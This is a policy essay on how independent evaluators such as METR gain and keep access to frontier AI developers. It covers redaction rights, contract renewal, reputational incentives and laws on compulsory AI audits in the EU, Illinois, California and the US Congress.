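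Accounts of these categories also differ. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes them as material Anthropic may ask METR to remove from a report, while NDTV describes much the same material as something METR can't see at all. The difference matters because METR can dispute a redaction of something it has read, but it can't tell readers that a document it never saw contradicted the company's claims.

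The right to disclose and dispute redactions makes outsiders more likely to notice a questionable one. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing the hidden information. But METR doesn't have to use this right, and in the Frontier Risk Report it acknowledged that it set a high bar for contesting redactions. A developer that wanted fewer complaints might therefore not need to restrict the right, because the evaluator might hold back to preserve a good relationship.

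A better approach here would be a contract that requires the evaluator to publish a list of every redaction, with its category, approximate length and whether it affected the conclusions. The evaluator then wouldn't need to decide each time whether a complaint was worth the trouble, and the developer couldn't reasonably take an entry as an insult. This would not work for every redaction, since even a description can sometimes reveal the secret.

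Banning developers from silently withdrawing from assessments would help readers judge the public record as a whole. If the developer and evaluator announced each assessment when they signed the contract, readers could see when a developer withdrew and no results appeared. A developer could still avoid this by learning in preliminary talks what the evaluator wanted to examine and then declining to sign. Evaluators could publish annual lists of proposed assessments that developers had refused, though evaluators that fear losing access might be reluctant.

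### Parity with the developer's own risk staff

None of these promises helps an evaluator that doesn't know what to look for, and this is the main reason to give evaluators the same access as the developer's own risk staff. Charnock and colleagues propose access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic has promised METR something close to this and, according to UA.News, encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

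A promise to show METR everything the developer's own risk team sees gives METR no more access than that team has. The developer could keep a sensitive project away from the team and still truthfully say that METR sees everything the team does. To prevent this, the developer could also agree to provide anything else the evaluator asks for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, as Charnock and colleagues propose.

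Security measures can also undermine parity. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion was to have a developer's employees watch embedded evaluators as they work. This might deter theft, but it conflicts with METR's request for private interviews, because an employee who wants to describe a problem will speak less freely if a colleague is watching. The developer could instead protect its files by recording which documents evaluators open, without observing the interviews.

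Parity of access also gives an evaluator more to lose. An evaluator that tests only finished models can do much of its work without the developer's permission, but one that has built its research around the developer's internal systems can't. Without some protection for future access, parity could therefore make the evaluator more dependent on the developer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic in November

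METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on November 5, was the first published test of some of these terms. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the project began well before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it.

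METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Its team was the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time and held about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team's time comes to roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, about nine times as much as METR put into testing Anthropic's monitoring in March. METR used Anthropic's free tokens mostly for data analysis.

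Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader power than the one it described for METR in October. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this power and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information, and it did so at the top of the report. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. A table in the report lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

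Readers of METR's October summary of OpenAI's monitoring had no comparable list, so the right to disclose redactions mattered, but it couldn't replace the missing evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR admitted that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

Some conclusions require more trust from the reader than others. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said the true figure might be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. METR also reported that other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. A sceptic can use these figures to see how far the estimate depends on METR's choices.

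The cause of the speedup is harder to check. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase in pace. Readers would need to know what was driving the progress to test this estimate, and McCandlish confirmed that Anthropic had chosen not to share that information.

METR also said it had seen no evidence of major obstacles that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident and had changed its understanding of such obstacles several times. thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of these obstacles, which makes one of the report's most important statements about the future especially hard for outsiders to assess.

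Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would be commercially harmful and would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about.

The safety part of this argument is reasonable, but it is hard to separate from the commercial part. Almost any useful fact about how Anthropic improves its models could help a competitor, so a rule of redacting such facts has no obvious limit. It also applies most strongly to the evidence that matters most in a study of research speed. Anthropic could reduce the problem without publishing more by letting a second evaluator read the private evidence under the same confidentiality rules and report whether it agreed with METR's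 interpretation. This would be especially useful because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

It is unclear whether Anthropic could have made these redactions under its October terms. Press accounts mention three categories of material that it can redact: customer data, legal advice and model architecture. The first two probably didn't explain the speedup. Some of the evidence may have concerned architecture, but details of training methods or computing power would fall outside all three categories. The contract may include others. When Anthropic announced the tiers, it gave information about computing and training as examples of commercially sensitive material that it can't share publicly. If METR's next report from inside the company has similar gaps, the October promise will have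 changed less than it seemed to.

METR still published criticism that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion document, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR read both the public and private versions of the August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

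Only someone with inside access could have made that comparison, which supports the case for parity. The publication of the criticism is also evidence that Anthropic didn't use its redaction power to remove every unwelcome judgement. But readers can't tell whether METR softened any of its own judgements, because they can't see most of the best evidence. Disclosing the developer's redactions does little to show whether the evaluator held back.

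### Can a developer take its promises back?

The blogger Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and this objection applies to every promise discussed here. The same Anthropic executives who made the promises can rewrite the tiers, move METR to a lower one or end the programme. On this view, better promises only change how an evaluator depends on the developer.

A promise in a signed contract would be harder to abandon than one in a blog post, but it might not restore lost access. Courts are generally more willing to award money for a broken contract than to force two organisations to keep working together. An evaluator that charges nothing would also struggle to put a price on its loss, so its main protection would be publicity.

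The best reply to Gyges is that a public promise makes revoking access more damaging to the developer. Before September, a developer that let an evaluator's access lapse was only declining to repeat a favour. Once a chief executive has promised access, reporters can call the same decision a broken promise, and customers, officials and the developer's own staff may ask what it wanted to hide.

An example with invented numbers shows when reputational damage would deter a developer from breaking its promise. Suppose the developer expects an evaluator's next report to do it 10 units of damage, and expects 40 units of damage to its reputation if outsiders discover a broken promise. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected damage from breaking the promise is 8, so the developer gains by ending access. If the chance is 50%, the expected damage is 20, so it does better to keep the evaluator.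 Promises to announce assessments and explain departures would therefore strengthen all the others by making breaches easier to detect. They wouldn't be enough if the next report threatened 50 units of damage, though the public might need that report most.

Events since September partly support each side. Anthropic sought more control than Amodei's words implied but eventually gave METR broad publication rights. OpenAI's November agreements fell short of Altman's pledge, although the pledge gave critics something to compare them with. Public promises seem to influence what developers offer without guaranteeing that they keep those promises in full.

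The largest gap in these promises is renewal. Charnock and colleagues describe Amodei's commitment to host evaluators as an ongoing arrangement, but it doesn't guarantee any particular evaluator a place. Anthropic could replace METR with Accenture after a harsh report and still have evaluators inside the company. Press accounts of METR's October terms mention no end date, notice period, or promise to continue the arrangement regardless of what METR finds.

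OpenAI has said it hopes for deeper relationships with evaluators, but that isn't a commitment to renew their agreements. Its agreements with Transluce and Apollo Research are short-term, so both organisations will need new permission soon if they want to continue. OpenAI could respect every term of Apollo's contract, including the limits on redactions, and still decide not to offer Apollo another one.

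## Can law take the decision about access away from developers?

A developer may be fined for breaking a law, whereas breaking a promise to an evaluator risks embarrassment. A law can also give a regulator the power to order access, so that evaluators don't need the developer's invitation. The European Union, Illinois and California have enacted laws on outside assessment of AI, and a federal bill is before Congress. The White House Accord, by contrast, is voluntary.

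The table puts the same five questions to each law. A dash means that summaries of the law don't settle the question.

| Law | Must the developer admit an outside assessor? | Who chooses the assessor? | Does it fix the depth of access? | May the assessor publish? | Does it bar retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, if the AI Office decides to evaluate | European Commission | No fixed level, but can include source code | The Commission decides | The developer can't dismiss the assessor |
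| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Usually, if it has signed | Developer | "Appropriate" access | Yes, for tests of released models | Yes, for tests of released models |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Developer | "Reasonably necessary" materials | The developer publishes a redacted copy | Only against some of its own employees |
| California SB 813 | No | Developer, if it wants an audit | No | Not addressed | No |
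| California AB 1405 | – (creates a register of auditors) | – | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, yearly, with further assessments of the largest developers | Developer, for the yearly audit | – | – | – |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Yes, for data from very large platforms | A national regulator approves researchers | Data the research needs | Yes | The platform can't withdraw approval |

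### Europe's power to demand access

The EU AI Act goes furthest in taking this decision away from developers. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't show whether it has complied with the law, or to investigate an EU-wide risk. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to impose these fines was due to begin on August 2, 2026.

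An expert appointed by the Commission doesn't need the developer's goodwill to start the job or to get the next one. This removes most of the developer's leverage, though an expert who also tests models by invitation may still want to stay on good terms with the company. The larger limitation is that the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model but doesn't require it to, so routine testing before each launch would still depend on invitations.

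The EU's code of practice partly fills this gap. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, though they still choose the evaluators. They can skip this testing if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

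Signatories must give these evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't say what this means in practice. It lets "appropriate" mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice is a somewhat circular standard, because it largely depends on what developers already do. If every developer gave evaluators one week, a developer could argue that one week was appropriate.

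The code protects evaluators best once a model is on the market. Signatories agree to give a number of outside evaluators free access to released models, including versions with fewer safeguards. They also agree not to sue these evaluators or cut them off for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators behave responsibly. A developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. But the developer chooses which applicants become evaluators, so it could honour all these terms and still reject a critic's next application.

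### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins (2026) explains in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* that California's and New York's existing laws on frontier developers do not require such audits.

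The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, especially the duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The developer decides what the framework says, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous. An auditor could therefore accurately report that a developer had followed its framework even if the framework was weak.

The law gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer must publish. It doesn't require the auditor to test any model. An auditor might argue that checking a reported test score requires access to the model, but the law doesn't settle this. The developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying.

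After the audit, the auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets a redacted copy. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret. Readers will therefore know roughly what is missing, but the law gives the auditor no right to dispute a redaction in public, and the developer can impose confidentiality.

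SB 315 bars retaliation only against the developer's employees who work on serious safety incidents. It protects them if they report a grave danger or a violation to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. If an employee took the same concern to an outside evaluator such as METR, this part of the law wouldn't protect either of them, though the state's general whistleblower law might help the employee.

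### Why a duty to be audited leaves some leverage in place

SB 315 requires a developer to be audited but lets it hire a different auditor the following year. The law forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bans any payment that depends on the audit's result. But an auditor on a fixed fee still has a reason to want to be rehired. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would disqualify it from auditing the company.

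Suppose the evaluator in the earlier illustration becomes an Illinois auditor and values its future fees at 30, on top of the 100 it already had at stake. If a blunt report still adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing the work, its expected loss from writing one rises from 10 to 13. It would still lose only 9 by softening the report, so the legal duty has made the problem slightly worse.

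The duty may also make a critic easier to replace. A developer that drops its only evaluator today has nobody independent to vouch for it. Under SB 315, it would have a new auditor and a new report to show customers within the year.

Financial auditing has a partial remedy for this. When an American public company changes its auditor, securities rules require it to announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor. The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account, and file that letter publicly. SB 315 has no equivalent, though Illinois could add one without changing the rest of the law.

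The penalties are modest. A developer that doesn't have the required audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, the first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, so an auditor who couldn't get a document would have to persuade that office to sue.

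### California's accreditation without a duty

California has started with the auditors, in a law that the governor signed on September 9, 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 1, 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Under the law, no developer has to hire one. A developer might do so anyway, because if someone sues it over harm caused by its AI, the court can consider an audit, although the audit doesn't decide the case.

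Kalkar and colleagues report that a companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. They also describe a Connecticut pilot under which the state can approve up to five verification organisations. Companies that pass verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Neither measure forces a company to give access to an evaluator it doesn't want.

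Under SB 813, however, the agency must consider whether an organisation has "no operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses. Most rules on auditors' independence concern money, but this wording could also cover access. If the agency reads it strictly, an evaluator that relies on a developer's free tokens, laptops and office space might not qualify.

A strict reading could disqualify the evaluators with the deepest access and favour firms that only read documents. The agency could instead ask whether the developer can withdraw what the evaluator relies on. This fits Adan and colleagues' argument that access must come with control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity.

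### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill combines an Illinois-style audit with a licensing system. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer as one that, over the preceding three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

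The bill would require every large developer to hire an auditor each year to check that it follows its own framework. Kalkar and colleagues report that very large developers would also be assessed every six months by federally licensed verification organisations. These organisations would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, so a developer couldn't pass simply by following weak rules of its own. The bill defines "good enough" as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

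The licence would also give an organisation a reason to report bad news. The Commerce Department would have to revoke it if models the organisation had verified turned out to be inadequately safe. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. An organisation that softened its report could lose this defence and go out of business.

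In the earlier illustration, this raises R, the loss the evaluator suffers if someone discovers the softening. With a 20% chance of discovery, R has to rise from 15 to above 20 before the evaluator does better by reporting bluntly. Losing a licence would probably be a larger loss than that. But the threat works only if someone discovers the failure, which could take years.

The bill's independence rules mostly concern funding. They require reporting on funding sources and checks on an organisation's staff and leaders, but don't mention dependence on access. The Commerce Department could add it when it writes the regulations. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether verification organisations are independent of the industry, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill would allow fines of up to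 $1 million per violation per day. If refusing access counted as one continuing violation, a month's refusal could bring $30 million in fines, compared with $1 million for a first offence in Illinois.

The effect of licensing would depend largely on who assigns a licensed organisation to a developer. If developers could choose from a list, each organisation would still have a reason to seem agreeable, because any other on the list would be a respectable alternative by virtue of its licence.

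### Letting someone else choose the assessor

In a field experiment in Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some polluting plants instead of letting the plants choose them, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than auditors chosen by the plants to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. It is still the best evidence that auditors become more honest when the company they audit can't pick or pay them.

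Kalkar and colleagues describe a version of this in British financial regulation, where the Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent expert review of a firm at the firm's expense. For AI, they suggest that a separate, impartial body settle disputes over information requests. A developer that objected to one would have to offer an alternative, and the body would decide whether the alternative was good enough.

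They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding. An evaluator could then report that a developer had withheld too much evidence to allow a conclusion, and the developer would gain little by withholding it.

Even an official auditor can fail to get the data it needs. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan, where the state's Auditor General asked the unemployment agency for data on an algorithmic system. The agency relied on an outside contractor to handle such requests and failed to produce credible, complete and timely data, which delayed later audits. A law on AI audits would therefore need to bind whoever holds the information.

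### Safe harbours for testing released models

Outsiders can test a released model without an invitation, but they risk a ban or a lawsuit. In 2024, researchers proposed a safe harbour that would protect these testers from both, including from claims under anti-hacking law. In return, testers would have to disclose vulnerabilities responsibly, as the proposal's supporters explain in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

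OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere permitted stress testing but made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic and Meta kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so researchers could learn only afterwards whether the protection applied. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt this kind of research from a copyright rule against bypassing technical protections.

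The most important commitment since then is probably the one in the EU's code of practice, though it covers only the evaluators that signatories select. Developers have also set up channels for reporting flaws. These are useful, but offering one doesn't commit a developer to leaving the reporter's account alone. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting channels, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Nine allowed public disclosure, but only three accepted anonymous reports, and of those three, only Anthropic's was run by a developer. Many of the researchers consulted for the paper didn't know the developers' channels existed.

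A full safe harbour would protect researchers who test models without an invitation, but developers would still choose whom to invite. A developer could let a critic keep an ordinary account and leave that critic out of the next pre-release test.

Testing after release also comes too late to stop a launch, and it misses internal models and whatever the public product's safeguards hide. Charnock and colleagues add that other researchers can repeat a test only if they can still use the same version of the model. A developer that updates or retires a model can therefore make a disputed finding impossible to check, even unintentionally. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that members of both chambers of Congress introduced legislation that month proposing tests before deployment.

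### Europe's right to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers studying risks to European society apply to a national regulator for data that a platform keeps private, instead of relying on an invitation from the company. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and publish their results free of charge.

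If the regulator approves the request, the platform has to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes and suggest other data or another method of access, but the regulator decides. The academics in the 2020 Facebook election project had no such recourse when Meta refused them data on which users were connected.

This route opened only on October 29, 2025, so it has produced few research results. Most enforcement has concerned a separate right to study data that is already public. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain such data. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access. This was the first fine, more than two years after the law began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023.

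A similar right for AI evaluators would need a faster procedure, because an unreleased model may be on sale before a regulator has finished considering an application, whereas last year's posts will usually still be available. The regulator could avoid this delay by vetting evaluators in advance and giving them a standing right to test every new model from a given developer.

### Objections to compulsory access

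Developers' security concerns are stronger when a law makes them admit an evaluator they wouldn't have chosen. An evaluator who studies a model's safety filters learns things that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues note that even limited technical access can reveal a model's size and design, and that evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally pass knowledge between them. They think these risks could probably be controlled with familiar precautions such as temporary accounts, records of which files evaluators open, and supervised reading rooms. Tools that would let an evaluator study a model without seeing its secrets aren't yet efficient enough for large models.

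These concerns justify conditions on access more than they justify a developer's veto. A regulator could check evaluators' security itself and bar those that leak, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. But a developer would bear most of the damage from a leak, and revoking the evaluator's licence afterwards wouldn't restore a trade secret. Industry critics of an earlier federal draft complained of an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

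There may also be too few qualified auditors. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* objects that SB 315 has no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors, and so "describes a profession that does not exist". METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took about 28 person-weeks and covered a fairly narrow subject. If a full assessment took ten times as much work, assessing six developers would take about 36 specialists a year, equal to most of METR's staff.

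A shortage of evaluators would make critics harder to replace, but it would also make auditors without ties to the industry harder to find. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. A law that required complete separation from the industry might leave hardly anyone able to do the work.

Finally, a government that controls access can misuse it. A Commerce Secretary created CAISI, the US government's own evaluator, and another could close it or change its purpose unless Congress writes it into law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would appoint the official who licenses verification organisations. An administration that wanted US AI companies to move faster could license lenient organisations, and one with a grudge against a particular company could send in hostile ones.

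An organisation that needs a federal licence would also have a reason to avoid findings that embarrass the government, for example about a model the military uses. Congress could reduce this pressure by giving the licensing official a fixed term and letting organisations appeal to a court if they lose their licences.
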